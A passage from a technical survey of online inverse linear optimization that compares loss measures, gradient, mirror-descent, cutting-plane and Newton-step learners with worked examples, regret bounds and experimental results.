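Adding the shortfall to the suboptimality loss of w_t gives

w*·(x_t − x̂_t) + w_t·(x̂_t − x_t) = (w_t − w*)·(x̂_t − x_t).

Summed over T rounds, the first term on the left is the regret, the second is the total suboptimality loss, and the right-hand side is the total error. When the agent chooses optimally, neither term on the left can be negative, because the agent's choice x_t is at least as good as x̂_t under w*, and the learner's recommendation x̂_t is at least as good as x_t under w_t. Any upper bound on the total error therefore also bounds the regret, although the learner can compute neither quantity.

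A low suboptimality loss would not be enough by itself. If the learner's estimate in round 1 were (0.501, 0.499), the suboptimality loss would be only 0.002, but the learner would still recommend the wrong option, with a shortfall of 0.2. Conversely, if the menu were (1, 0) and (0, 0.76), an estimate of (1, 0) would have a suboptimality loss of 1 but a shortfall of only 0.008. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) points out that, in general, a bound on one of the two sums does not bound the other, and proves limits on the total error for that reason.

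The identity also implies that the total error in one round is at most ‖w_t − w*‖ times ‖x̂_t − x_t‖, so an estimate close to w* cannot cause a large shortfall on a menu of bounded diameter. When the total error is positive, a small enough step from w_t in the direction x_t − x̂_t brings the estimate closer to w*, and gradient methods use this fact.

Total error and suboptimality loss make sense only for a learner that recommends the best option under its estimate. An improper learner may have no estimate, but its regret is still well defined because the shortfall depends only on what it recommends.

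### Regret against w* and against the best fixed estimate

In most of online learning, regret has a slightly different meaning. For any loss ℓ_t, it is the learner's summed loss minus the lowest sum that any single estimate could have achieved with full knowledge of all T rounds:

Σ ℓ_t(w_t) − min over w of Σ ℓ_t(w).

For the shortfall, the suboptimality loss and the prediction loss, the choice of comparison makes no difference if the agent never errs and always breaks ties in the same way as the learner. The estimate w* then has zero loss in every round and no estimate can do better, so the regret is just the learner's summed loss. If the agent sometimes errs, every fixed estimate may have a positive loss, and the choice of comparison matters.

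The simple loss behaves differently because it keeps the recommendation x̂_t fixed when the estimate w varies. It equals the sum of the shortfall and the suboptimality loss at w = w_t, but not necessarily elsewhere. In round 1, for example, the estimate (0, 1) would have recommended the agent's choice, so its shortfall and suboptimality loss would both be zero, but its simple loss is (−0.6, 0.2)·(1, −1) = −0.8. Keeping x̂_t fixed gives Chen and Kılınç-Karzan a loss that is linear in w. The unknown w* adds only a constant, so the learner knows the gradient, x̂_t − x_t, without knowing the loss's value.

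Their Proposition 1 relates the different regrets. For an agent that makes no errors and any sequence of estimates, it states that:

- the regrets for the suboptimality loss, the shortfall and prediction loss are all non-negative;
- the first two add up to the sum of the simple losses of the estimates w_t, which is the total error;
- the regret for the simple loss is at least as large as that sum.

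The last part holds because w* has a simple loss of zero in every round, so the total simple loss of the best fixed estimate is at most zero. An algorithm that keeps the regret for the simple loss small therefore also keeps the suboptimality loss and the shortfall small.

The fixed estimate that minimises the simple loss can describe the agent poorly. Suppose the learner keeps the estimate (1, 0) for all three rounds of the running example. It is wrong in rounds 1 and 2 and right in round 3, and the differences x̂_t − x_t add up to (1.6, −1.5). Among non-negative weights that sum to 1, the vector (0, 1) minimises the summed simple loss. But (0, 1) would have recommended the wrong option in round 3, and the simple loss does not penalise it because the learner's actual recommendation in that round was correct. Scaled to sum to 1, w* is (3/7, 4/7). The learner's regret for the simple loss is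 3.1 against (0, 1) but only about 1.77 against w*.

Bärmann and colleagues observe that, with such weights, the best fixed estimate under a linear loss puts all the weight on one feature. They call that estimate "rather meaningless" in this setting and measure regret against w* instead. Sakaue and colleagues prefer to make the suboptimality loss the objective and use the linear loss to minimise it, because the estimate with the lowest total suboptimality loss is a more plausible account of the agent's tastes. This choice does not change the bounds on total error, because a guarantee that holds against every fixed estimate also holds against w*.

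### When prediction loss follows

Proposition 1 does not limit how far the predicted actions are from the actual ones. Corollary 1 of Chen and Kılınç-Karzan does so for costs that are strongly convex in the action, or equivalently for strongly concave utilities. A utility is strongly concave with parameter γ if, at distance r from any point, it lies at least γr²/2 below its tangent at that point. Under this condition, for every estimate the learner might use,

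regret for the suboptimality loss ≥ (γ/2) × regret for prediction loss.

The inequality comes from Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues. It holds because a strongly concave utility decreases at least quadratically with distance from its maximum. If the agent's action is at distance r from the predicted one, its utility under the learner's estimate is lower by at least γr²/2.

The quadratic utility wx − x² has γ = 2. An agent with w = 4 takes 2 units, while a learner that estimates w = 6 predicts 3, so the prediction loss is 1. Under the learner's estimate, 3 units are worth 9 and 2 units are worth 8, so the suboptimality loss is also 1 and the inequality holds with equality.

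The proof also requires a convex menu, one that contains every mixture of its options. Without convexity, the result can fail. Suppose the same good comes only in whole units, the true weight is 4.9 and the estimate is 5.1. The agent takes 2 units because they are worth 5.8 to it, while 3 units are worth 5.7. The learner predicts 3 units because, under its estimate, they are worth 6.3 and 2 units are worth 6.2. The prediction loss is again 1, but the suboptimality loss is only 0.1.

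For linear utilities γ is zero, so the corollary gives no information. Sakaue and colleagues instead assume that any other option x on the menu is worse than the agent's choice x_t by at least Δ‖x_t − x‖ under w*. The distance between the predicted and actual choices is then at most the shortfall divided by Δ, and these distances sum to at most the regret divided by Δ. On a menu with flat sides, the condition holds if the agent has a unique best corner and w* is not too close to a direction that would make another corner equally good.

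### Averages, totals and counts

Bärmann and colleagues prove that one of their algorithms keeps the average total error per round at or below 2K√(ln d / T), where d is the number of features, T is the number of rounds, and K is the largest difference in any one feature between two options on the same menu. The bound assumes that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. With ten features and K = 1, the bound on the average falls to 0.1 after about 920 rounds and to 0.05 after about 3,700. Between those two points, the bound on the error summed over all rounds doubles from about 92 to about 184.

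A planner who will use the learner for a long time and can tolerate early mistakes only needs the average error to approach zero. The total error matters more to the hospital resident, because every shortfall means a worse treatment for some patient. A horizon-free bound limits that harm to a fixed amount however many patients arrive, whereas a bound that grows with √T allows the harm to keep increasing.

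Neither figure guarantees that the learner's latest estimate is good. A learner can do well for 999 rounds and badly in the next. If the menus and choices are independent draws from one distribution, the learner's estimates can be averaged into a single one for later use. Sakaue and colleagues prove that the expected suboptimality loss of this average on a new draw exceeds that of w* by at most 1/T times the expected regret for that loss. The proof depends on convexity, which makes the loss of an average no higher than the average of the losses. The same reasoning does not work for the shortfall.

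Some users would rather know how often the learner is wrong. Regret directly bounds the number of serious errors. If N rounds each have a shortfall of at least ε, the regret is at least Nε, so N is at most the regret divided by ε. For instance, if the average shortfall is 0.1, at most a fifth of the rounds can have a shortfall of 0.5 or more.

Counting every wrong prediction requires an extra assumption, since otherwise the learner could be wrong many times at almost no cost. Bärmann and colleagues assume that whenever the learner's recommendation differs from the agent's choice, it is worse by at least some Δ > 0 under w*. Let N be the number of such rounds. Each adds at least Δ to the regret, so their bound gives

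NΔ ≤ 2K√(T ln d), and therefore N ≤ 2K√(T ln d)/Δ.

The paper's Corollary 3.9 gives the bound as 2K√(T ln d / Δ), with Δ under the square root, but the proof does not support this. Doubling every feature doubles both K and Δ and leaves the number of wrong predictions unchanged, so a valid bound of this form can depend on K and Δ only through the ratio K/Δ, and the printed one does not. The difference is large when Δ is small. With K = 1, ten features, 10,000 rounds and Δ = 0.1, the correct bound, 2K√(T ln d) / Δ, is about 3,035 wrong predictions, while the printed formula gives about 960.

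A gap exists if the agent has a unique best option, all features are 0 or 1, and the weights are fractions. With weights of 3/7 and 4/7, every option's value is a multiple of 1/7, so options with different values differ by at least 1/7. But weights with ten decimal places could make the gap as small as one ten-billionth, which would make the bound useless in practice.

The same algorithm can look very different when judged by its regret than by its number of mistakes. Kitaoka analyses a second-order method on menus of whole-number options with a unique best choice. The bound on its regret grows roughly as d², where d is the number of features, while the bound on its mistakes grows exponentially in d. Neither bound depends on the number of rounds, T. Together, the bounds allow the learner to make many mistakes, as long as most of them add little to the regret.

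A count has the practical advantage that the learner can keep it without knowing w*. It is reliable only if ties are rare.

### Matching the measure to the purpose

| Purpose | Suitable measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending options that the agent would value | Regret | The learner cannot compute it |
| Updating the estimate after each choice | Suboptimality loss | It shrinks when the weights shrink |
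| Proving a guarantee for a learner that keeps an estimate | Total error | It does not apply to improper learners |
| Forecasting quantities or settings | Prediction loss | It is hard to minimise and depends on units |
| Limiting serious mistakes | Rounds with a shortfall above ε | The designer must choose ε |
| Reproducing the agent's exact choices | Number of wrong predictions | Small gaps and ties make it uninformative |
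| Interpreting the weights or using them on new kinds of menu | Distance to w* | It is measurable only in simulations, and narrow menus may leave it large |

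## Updating the estimate with gradient steps

After a wrong recommendation, the difference x̂_t − x_t is a subgradient of the suboptimality loss and the gradient of the simple loss. A learner can therefore improve its estimate by moving the weights a short way in the opposite direction, which raises the score of the agent's choice relative to the learner's recommendation. The first online methods for this problem all work this way. They need little computation and store almost nothing except the current estimate.

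### The basic algorithm

Bärmann and colleagues adapt online gradient descent, which Zinkevich introduced in 2003 for general convex losses. The learner needs a convex, closed and bounded candidate set W that contains w*, and it can start from any estimate w_1 in W. Each round t has four steps.

1. The learner uses the linear optimisation oracle to find x̂_t, a best option on the menu under w_t, and recommends it.
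2. It observes the agent's choice x_t and computes g_t = x̂_t − x_t.
3. It moves from w_t to w_t − η_t g_t, where the step size η_t is a positive number.
4. If this point lies outside W, the learner replaces it with the nearest point of W. The result is w_{t+1}.

When the recommendation matches the agent's choice, g_t is zero and the estimate doesn't change. Otherwise, the weight on each feature falls in proportion to how much more of it the recommendation had than the agent's choice. Step 4, called projection, is easy for simple sets. If W is a ball around the origin, for example, the learner just shortens any vector that falls outside it.

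### A run on three menus

We use the agent with w* = (0.6, 0.8) and the three menus from the running example. W is the disc of radius 1 around the origin, the step size is 0.5, and the first estimate is (1, 0), which is 0.89 away from w*.

| Round | Estimate w_t | Recommended | Agent's choice | Shortfall | New estimate | New distance to w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.20 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.32 |
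| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.04 | (0.2, 0.75) | 0.40 |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.75) | (0.2, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 0.08 | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.30 |

In round 2, for instance, g_2 = (0.6, −0.5), so the learner subtracts 0.3 from the first weight and adds 0.25 to the second. This correction is in the right direction, but the step size of 0.5 overshoots and leaves the estimate further from w*. Any step size below about 0.295 would have brought the estimate closer.

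The final estimate, (0.6, 0.5), would repeat the mistakes from rounds 1 and 2. For round 2, it gives the rejected option a score of 0.59 and the chosen option only 0.48. The three choices show that w_2/w_1 lies between 1.2 and 1.6, but the learner does not keep these constraints, and its correction in round 3 undid much of the previous two.

If the learner sees the same three menus again, it gets the first and third wrong and the second right. Its estimate is then about (0.50, 0.75), with a ratio of 1.5, and gives the right recommendation on all three.

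### Why the total error grows no faster than √T

A single step can make the estimate worse, but the error accumulated over many rounds is bounded. Let L be the largest distance between two points of W, K₂ the largest Euclidean distance between two options on the same menu, and e_t = (w_t − w*)·g_t the total error in round t. Suppose for now that the step size η is constant.

Projection onto a convex set never moves a point further from any member of the set, and w* is a member of W. Therefore

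‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² ≤ ‖w_t − ηg_t − w*‖² = ‖w_t − w*‖² − 2ηe_t + η²‖g_t‖².

Rearranging gives

e_t ≤ (‖w_t − w*‖² − ‖w_{t+1} − w*‖²)/(2η) + η‖g_t‖²/2.

In the sum over T rounds, all the squared distances cancel except the first and the last. The first is at most L², the last cannot be negative, and ‖g_t‖ is at most K₂. Hence

Σ e_t ≤ L²/(2η) + ηK₂²T/2.

The step size η = L/(K₂√T) makes the two terms equal, and the bound becomes LK₂√T. When the agent chooses optimally, the regret is at most the total error, so the same bound applies to the regret.

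As a check, the total errors in the run above are 1.2, 0.09 and 0.295, which add up to 1.585. The learner never had to project, so the inequality for e_t holds with equality, and its right-hand side also adds up to 1.585 over the three rounds.

The proof never assumes that g_t was fixed in advance, so it still holds when the recommendation x̂_t, and therefore the loss, depends on the learner's own estimate w_t. Sakaue and colleagues point out that online learning methods are designed to cope with an opponent who reacts in this way. Chen and Kılınç-Karzan advise more caution with randomised methods that bound only the expected regret, because the dependence between estimates and losses can invalidate steps in the proofs for those methods. They therefore use deterministic methods.

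The disc in the example contains the zero vector, which designers usually exclude, but the bound still holds. An estimate of zero has no suboptimality loss, but the total error also includes the shortfall. If the learner recommends a worse option while its estimate is zero, g_t is nonzero, so the estimate moves.

Regret of order √T is the best possible when an adversary can pick any sequence of linear losses. In this problem, however, all the agent's choices must agree with a single w*. Later methods use this restriction to achieve regret that grows only logarithmically (*Online Inverse Linear Optimization*) or stays bounded (Sakaue).

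### Choosing the step size

The constant step L/(K₂√T) requires the learner to know the horizon. If it doesn't, it can use the shrinking step η_t = L/(K₂√t). By the same argument, the distance terms then add up to at most LK₂√T/2. The terms with ‖g_t‖² add up to at most LK₂√T, because 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T is less than 2√T. Dividing the sum of the two by T gives the guarantee that Bärmann and colleagues state for gradient descent:

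average total error ≤ 3LK₂/(2√T).

Not knowing the horizon therefore raises the bound by 50%. A step size of 1/√t also works and can be set without knowing L or K₂, but its bound is proportional to L²/2 + K₂², which is much larger than 3LK₂/2 when L and K₂ differ greatly.

Worst-case bounds don't show which step works better in practice. Bärmann and colleagues tried both on one simulated problem with 1,000 indivisible goods and 1,000 rounds. After 10 rounds, the average total error was 0.08 with the shrinking step and 0.26 with the constant one. After 100 rounds, the errors were 0.02 and 0.03, and by the end both were below 0.01. The shrinking step starts about 32 times as large as the constant one, which probably explains its early lead.

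If the step shrinks every round, a learner that is usually right makes only small corrections when it is wrong. After 99 correct recommendations, the step for the first mistake is only a tenth of its original size, even though the learner has not yet changed its estimate. Kitaoka instead shrinks the step only after a mistake, so the k-th correction has a size proportional to 1/√k regardless of how many rounds were correct. The proof still works because rounds without a mistake add nothing to the total error, and the number of mistakes replaces T in the bound. With an additional assumption about how clearly the right options stand out, Kitaoka shows that this number is finite.

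### Multiplicative weights

If the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, the learner can update them by multiplying instead of adding and subtracting. In the multiplicative weights method of Bärmann and colleagues, every weight starts at 1/d. After a wrong recommendation, the learner divides x̂_t − x_t by the largest absolute value among its entries, which gives a vector y_t with entries between −1 and 1. It then multiplies the i-th weight by 1 − ηy_{t,i} and rescales all the weights to sum to 1, so it never needs to project.

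Suppose the estimate is (0.5, 0.5), the step size is 0.2 and the learner faces the menu from round 2. The difference (0.6, −0.5) becomes (1, −0.83), so the first weight falls to 0.4 and the second rises to about 0.583. After rescaling, the estimate is (0.41, 0.59), which gives the right recommendation on all three menus of the running example. The earlier starting point, (1, 0), would not work here because a weight of zero stays at zero when multiplied.

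With η = √(ln d / T), this is the algorithm whose bound appeared earlier:

average total error ≤ 2K√(ln d / T),

where K is again the largest difference in any single feature. This step size depends on the horizon too. If the horizon is unknown, the learner can apply the doubling trick: it restarts the method for blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds, each time with the step size that suits the block. The bounds for the blocks add up to at most about 3.4 times the bound for a known horizon.

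Bärmann and colleagues expect multiplicative weights to do better than gradient descent when there are many features and no negative weights. They write K for both measures of a menu's width and set L to √d, so their gradient bound grows with √d while their multiplicative weights bound grows only with √(ln d). But the largest distance between two vectors of non-negative weights that sum to 1 is √2, however many features there are. The number of features affects the gradient bound through K₂ instead, which can be anything from K to √d times K.

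Which method has the smaller bound therefore depends on how many features distinguish the options on a menu. With 1,000 features and K = 1, the bound for multiplicative weights is about 5.3/√T. If no two options on a menu differ in more than six features, the bound for gradient descent is at most 5.2/√T. If some options differ by 1 in all 1,000 features, the bound for gradient descent is about 67/√T. In a simulation with 50 divisible goods and 500 rounds, Bärmann and colleagues found that the two methods performed very similarly.

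Multiplicative weights cannot represent a feature that the agent dislikes. *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (2021) uses both multiplicative weights and gradient descent as baselines in a market where all utilities are non-negative, but only gradient descent in a second experiment where w* may point in any direction. A designer can avoid this restriction by entering every feature twice, once with its sign reversed, if the sum of the true weights' absolute values has a known limit.

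### Mirror descent as the general form

Chen and Kılınç-Karzan point out that both methods are special cases of online mirror descent. In this method, w_{t+1} is the vector w in W that minimises

η g_t·w + V(w, w_t).

The first term is lower for weights that favour the agent's choice over the recommendation. The second, called the Bregman distance, is larger for weights further from the current estimate. The designer picks a strongly convex function ω, and V(w, v) is the gap at w between ω and its tangent at v:

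V(w, v) = ω(w) − ω(v) − ∇ω(v)·(w − v).

| Function ω(w) | Distance V(w, v) | Resulting update |
|---|---|---|
| ½‖w‖² | ½‖w − v‖² | Gradient step followed by projection |
| Σ w_i ln w_i, for weights that sum to 1 | Σ w_i ln(w_i/v_i) | Multiply w_i by exp(−ηg_{t,i}), then rescale |

The update in the second row is the exponential version of multiplicative weights. For small steps, exp(−ηg_{t,i}) is close to 1 − ηg_{t,i}, and Bärmann and colleagues note that the two versions have essentially the same bound.

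One theorem covers every choice of ω. Let Ω be the largest value of V between the starting estimate and any point of W, and let G be an upper bound on the size of the gradients, in a norm that matches ω. The regret for the simple loss is then at most G√(2ΩT), and the total error is at most this regret. With equal starting weights and the second ω in the table, Ω is ln d and G is K, so the average total error is at most K√(2 ln d / T). This bound is lower than that of Bärmann and colleagues by a factor of √2.

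Theorem 1 in Chen and Kılınç-Karzan's paper gives the step size as 2Ω/(G²T), but the proof needs the square root of this expression, so implementations should use the square root. With the printed step, the argument gives only a bound of G²T/2 + Ω, which grows in proportion to T and so gives no useful guarantee about the average.

### Refitting to all past choices

Gradient methods can repeat old mistakes. Bärmann and colleagues consider an alternative called follow-the-leader, in which the learner picks the weights with the lowest total suboptimality loss on the data so far in each round. They show with a counterexample that its average regret need not go to zero.

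For example, suppose w* = (0, 1) and the learner always chooses the vector with the smallest second weight among the non-negative vectors that sum to 1 and fit all past choices. Each menu contains (p, 0) and (0, 0.5), where p takes the values 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on, rising towards 0.2 without reaching it. The agent always takes (0, 0.5). Each choice shows only that w_2/w_1 is at least 2p, so the learner moves to a ratio of exactly 2p, which is too low for the next menu. It therefore recommends (p, 0) and loses 0.5 in every round.

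A gradient learner makes only two mistakes on these menus when it uses the same candidate set, a step size of 0.5 and a starting estimate of (1, 0). Each correction depends on how much the two options differ, not on how close the old estimate came to ranking them correctly.

Adding a strongly convex penalty repairs follow-the-leader by keeping the estimate off the edge of what the data allow. Sakaue and colleagues analyse a learner of this type that minimises the penalty plus the inner product of w with the sum of all past g_t, and obtain a bound of order √T. Plain refitting also did worse in the simulation with 50 divisible goods. Bärmann and colleagues attribute its slower convergence to large errors in the early rounds.

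### Implicit updates and the bilevel method

A gradient step uses only the slope of the loss at the current estimate. An implicit update, which Brian Kulis and Peter Bartlett introduced to online learning in 2010, uses the whole loss function. The next estimate is the w in W that minimises

½‖w − w_t‖² + η_t ℓ_t(w).

A gradient step and an implicit update can differ when the loss is not linear. In round 1 of the running example, a gradient step of size 1 takes the estimate from (1, 0) to (0, 1). An implicit update with the suboptimality loss stops at (0.5, 0.5), where the two options tie, because the loss is zero there. The simple loss is linear, so an implicit update with squared distance is exactly a gradient step followed by projection.

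*Generalized Inverse Optimization through Online Learning* (Dong, Chen and Zeng, 2018) combines implicit updates with the prediction loss. This creates a bilevel problem. The outer problem is to choose the weights. The loss of each candidate w depends on an inner problem, which is to find the action the agent would choose if its weights were w.

For the quadratic utility w·x − ½xᵀPx and a menu of all x with a_j·x ≤ b_j, the method replaces the inner problem with its optimality conditions. An action x on the menu is best under w exactly when there are numbers u_j ≥ 0 such that w − Px = Σ u_j a_j, with u_j = 0 for every limit that x does not reach. A yes-or-no variable for each limit records whether u_j is zero or the limit binds. This gives a single mixed-integer second-order cone program, which a commercial solver can handle. The learner has to solve a new one after every wrong prediction,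 and each extra limit doubles the number of possible yes-or-no combinations.

But unlike a gradient step on the simple loss, the method can learn an unknown limit, such as a shopper's budget, and its guarantee extends to noisy observations. In tests with ten products and 1,000 rounds, Dong and colleagues found it far faster than solving one large problem with all the data so far.

Dong and colleagues prove that the regret for prediction loss grows no faster than √T if the step is proportional to 1/√t, but the proof needs the prediction loss to be convex. They ensure this by assuming that the best action under a mixture of two weight vectors lies close to the same mixture of the best actions under each vector. They consider this assumption realistic in many situations, but Chen and Kılınç-Karzan call it restrictive and very hard to verify. According to Chen and Kılınç-Karzan, Dong and colleagues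 identify only one example that satisfies it, a quadratic utility with a menu that always includes the action the agent would take if it faced no limits. The best action is then P⁻¹w, which is linear in w, and the prediction loss is a convex quadratic.

A single binding limit can break this convexity. Suppose an agent has the utility wx − ½x² for one good and can take at most 1 unit. Its best action is w units up to w = 1, and 1 unit for any larger weight. If the true weight is 0.5, the agent takes half a unit. Every estimate above 1 predicts 1 unit, so all of them have the same prediction loss of 0.25. Suppose the learner's estimate is 3 and the step size is 1. An implicit update leaves the estimate at 3, because moving it to 1 would add 2 to the distance term and the loss could fall by at most 0.25. Gradient steps on the simple loss lower the estimate by 0.5 each round and reach the true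 weight after five rounds.

### Experiments with error-free choices

In 2021, Chen and Kılınç-Karzan compared three updates: mirror descent, an implicit update with the simple loss, and the bilevel method with the prediction loss. Each setting had 50 randomly generated instances, each with 50 goods and 500 rounds. The true weights were random and non-negative, and they summed to 1. Prices and budgets changed every round, and the learner saw the agent's choices without error. In the main experiments, the agent had a quadratic utility with a known matrix P.

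With a single budget limit, all three methods learned at a similar rate, whichever loss was used to measure it, but their run times were very different. Run times hardly varied between instances, so the reported times are for one instance chosen at random.

| Method | Problem to solve in each update | Time for one run |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent | None, a formula gives the new weights | About 0.08 seconds |
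| Implicit update with the simple loss | A convex program | 2.03 seconds |
| Implicit update with the prediction loss | A mixed-integer program | 146 seconds |

The gap between the first two rows is weak evidence about implicit updates in general. The implicit update used squared distance, which makes it a projected gradient step, but it was computed with a general-purpose solver. A dedicated projection routine would probably have removed most of the gap. The 146 seconds, by contrast, reflect a harder problem, with yes-or-no variables for the budget and for each of the 50 goods.

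The second setting replaced the single budget with ten resource limits, so each menu was a polytope, a region with flat sides. The average regret of the two simple-loss methods still fell towards zero, but the average regret of the prediction-loss method levelled off above zero for every loss that Chen and Kılınç-Karzan measured. They explain that these menus need not satisfy the condition that makes the prediction loss convex. Without convexity, the √T guarantee no longer applies, and the learner can settle on a poor estimate that no nearby weights improve on.

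This can't be the whole explanation, because the menus with a single budget generally violated the condition too. With the paper's settings, the basket that a typical shopper would buy without any limits costs more than the largest budget she could receive. How often the set of binding limits changes is probably what matters. As long as the same limits bind, the predicted action changes linearly with the weights and the prediction loss is convex. The loss can stop being convex where the set of binding limits changes, and ten resource limits allow many more such changes than one budget does.

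The simple-loss methods also work where the bilevel method has no practical solver. When goods came only in whole units, the optimality conditions behind the mixed-integer program no longer applied, so the experiment ran mirror descent without comparing it to the bilevel method. Its regret for the shortfall and the suboptimality loss differed only slightly from its regret with divisible goods. In another test, the agent minimised a weighted sum of squared quantities while spending a fixed budget. Mirror descent took 0.12 seconds and had noticeably lower regret than the implicit simple-loss update, which took 2.02 seconds.

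These experiments measure the learner while it still receives feedback. Bärmann and colleagues also tested the learner after feedback stops, using multiplicative weights on a problem with indivisible goods. They stopped updating it after 100 rounds and had it make recommendations for another 900. The latest estimate did about as well as the true weights. The average of all 100 estimates did much worse, presumably because it included the poor early ones. Yet the average is the estimate with a guarantee for independent draws. This was a single instance, but it suggests that a designer should test both estimates on fresh menus before choosing one.

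## Methods whose regret grows only logarithmically

Regret can grow more slowly than √T here because all the agent's choices must be consistent with the same w* that defines the regret. If the learner's estimate is well inside the set of candidates that fit all past choices, the learner can make a mistake that adds a lot of regret only while that set is still wide, and the agent's choice then rules out a sizable part of the set.

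The effect is strongest with a single unknown. Suppose w* is a number between 0 and 1, and the learner guesses a number and is told whether w* is above or below it. A learner that always guesses the midpoint of the remaining interval is off by at most 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, so its total error never exceeds 1. With d weights, the set of candidates can become very thin in some directions and stay wide in others, which makes halving much harder to exploit.

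### The cutting-plane game

*Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) reduced the choice problem to a geometric game. The vector w* lies somewhere in the unit ball, and each round has three steps.

1. The learner names a point p_t.
2. An adversary who has seen p_t replies with a vector v_t of length 1 such that (w* − p_t)·v_t ≥ 0. In other words, w* lies at least as far along v_t as p_t does.
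3. The learner loses (w* − p_t)·v_t, the distance from w* to the flat boundary that passes through p_t at right angles to v_t.

Older cutting-plane methods are judged by how many replies they need before one boundary passes within a distance δ of w*. The ellipsoid method, for example, needs on the order of d² log(1/δ) replies. Later boundaries can still be far from w*, so Gollapudi and colleagues instead add up the distances from w* to the boundaries over all T rounds.

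A learner for this game also solves the choice problem when all options lie in the unit ball. It uses p_t as its estimate w_t and recommends a best option x̂_t under it. If the agent takes the same option, the shortfall is zero and the game does not advance. Otherwise, let δ_t = x_t − x̂_t and let the reply be v_t = δ_t/‖δ_t‖. Since x̂_t is best under p_t and x_t is best under w*,

p_t·δ_t ≤ 0 ≤ w*·δ_t.

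Subtracting gives (w* − p_t)·δ_t ≥ 0, so the reply obeys the rules. The shortfall satisfies

w*·δ_t ≤ (w* − p_t)·δ_t = ‖δ_t‖ × (loss in the game) ≤ 2 × (loss in the game),

because two points in the unit ball are at most 2 apart. Summed over all rounds, the regret is at most twice the regret in the game. The middle expression is the round's total error, so the same bound covers that too.

In round 1 of the running example, p_1 = (1, 0) and δ_1 = (−1, 1). The loss in the game is 1.2/√2, or about 0.85, while the shortfall is only 0.2. The reduction also discards information. The agent's choice shows that w*·δ_1 ≥ 0, but the game records only the weaker inequality w*·δ_1 ≥ p_1·δ_1 = −1.

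### The circumcentre rule

*Contextual Inverse Optimization* gave the first logarithmic bound. It works with angles because the length of w* never affects a choice. The circumcentre of a candidate set is the direction that minimises the largest angle to any candidate, and the uncertainty angle α is that minimised angle. If w* has length 1, no two options on a menu are more than 1 apart, and α is below 90°, a learner that uses the circumcentre loses at most sin α on the next menu. No rule can guarantee a smaller loss for every candidate set with that angle.

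After the three choices in the running example, w_2/w_1 lies between 1.2 and 1.6, so the direction of w* lies between about 50.2° and 58.0°. The circumcentre is at 54.1° and α is 3.9°, so the next shortfall is at most about 0.07.

Used repeatedly, however, this rule can have regret proportional to T, because the circumcentre may lie on the edge of the candidate set. For example, if a round cone is cut in half along its axis, the circumcentre of each half is the original axis, which lies on the flat face. An adversary can then offer two options that the learner ranks wrongly by a tiny margin, so that the agent's choice removes only a thin slice of the candidate set along that face. If w* is far from the face, the learner incurs substantial regret and learns almost nothing, and the adversary can repeat this with a thinner slice.

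*Contextual Inverse Optimization* addresses this problem by surrounding the candidates with an ellipsoidal cone, whose cross-section is an ellipsoid, and using the cone's axis as the estimate, since the axis is always well inside the cone. After a mistake, the learner cuts the cone through its axis and fits a new cone around the remaining half. This shrinks the volume of the cross-section by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d−1))), where d is the number of features. With ten features, the reduction is only about 5%.

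These updates can also stretch the cone in directions where it was already long. The learner therefore skips an update when the cone's half-width in the direction of the mistake is at most d/T. Each skipped round adds at most d/T to the regret, so together they add at most d. If the initial candidates fit into a cone with α below 90°, the regret is of order d² ln T. Without that assumption, the learner works in the subspace spanned by the differences it has seen so far and adds a dimension when a new difference points well outside it. The regret is then of order d⁴ ln T. In simulations of consumers filling a knapsack, both versions beat gradient descent and multiplicative weights in every instance tested.

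### The centroid rule

Gollapudi and colleagues lowered the bound to order d ln T by having the learner guess a centroid, the average of all the points in a set. By Grünbaum's theorem, any flat cut through the centroid of a convex set leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37%, on each side, so the learner removes at least a fixed share of the volume whichever direction the adversary picks.

Removing volume from the candidate set does not by itself limit the regret, because the set could get thinner every round while staying just as wide. To prevent this, the learner inflates the set by adding every point within 1/T of it, and names the centroid of the inflated set. The inflated set's volume starts at no more than 2^d times that of the unit ball, and can't fall below T^(−d) times that of the unit ball because the set always contains a ball of radius 1/T.

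The proof then sorts the rounds by the width of the candidate set along v_t.

- If the width is at least 50d/T, the inflated volume falls by at least 10%. (The guarantee is lower than 37% because inflating the remaining candidates adds back a layer along the cut.) This can happen at most about 9.5 d ln(2T) times, and each time costs at most 2.
- If the width is less than 50d/T, the loss is too. All such rounds together cost at most 50d.

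A larger inflation would increase the regret from narrow rounds, while a smaller one would reduce the lower bound on the volume and allow more wide rounds.

The same paper also proves a regret bound that does not depend on T. The learner picks the centre of the John ellipsoid, an ellipsoid inside the candidate set that would cover the set if enlarged by a factor of d. Its regret is at most of order d^(2(d+1)), which is 10²² for ten features. The proof gives a similar bound for the centroid without inflation. Gollapudi and colleagues had no meaningful lower bound for either rule, and left open whether their regret can be this large.

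The centroid takes a lot of computation to find because every mistake adds a constraint to the description of the candidate set. Exact computation is intractable in general, so a program has to estimate the centroid by random sampling. According to *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, getting within 1/T of the centroid takes about d⁴T² test points, each checked against up to T constraints of d numbers. That makes d⁵T³ operations in a single round, or 10¹⁴ for ten features and 1,000 rounds. The paper describes the circumcentre method as similarly demanding, but this seems to overstate the computation needed for the pointed-cone version, which stores only the matrices that describe the current cone.

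### The online Newton step

*Online Inverse Linear Optimization* reaches order d ln T without storing any constraints. For a candidate w, define

r_t(w) = (w_t − w)·(x̂_t − x_t),

which at w = w* is the round's total error e_t. The method replaces the simple loss with the surrogate

ℓ_t(w) = −η r_t(w) + η² r_t(w)².

The first term is the simple loss, multiplied by η and shifted by a constant. The second adds curvature in the only direction in which this round's loss varies. Elad Hazan, Amit Agarwal and Satyen Kale introduced the online Newton step in 2007 for losses with this kind of curvature and showed that its regret is at most C d ln T for some constant C.

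The bound on the total error follows in a few lines. The surrogate is zero at the learner's own estimate, because r_t(w_t) = 0. Comparing the learner with w* therefore gives

Σ (η e_t − η² e_t²) ≤ C d ln T.

When the agent chooses optimally, e_t is never negative. Let B be an upper bound on it, determined by the sizes of the candidate set and the menus. Then e_t² ≤ B e_t, and

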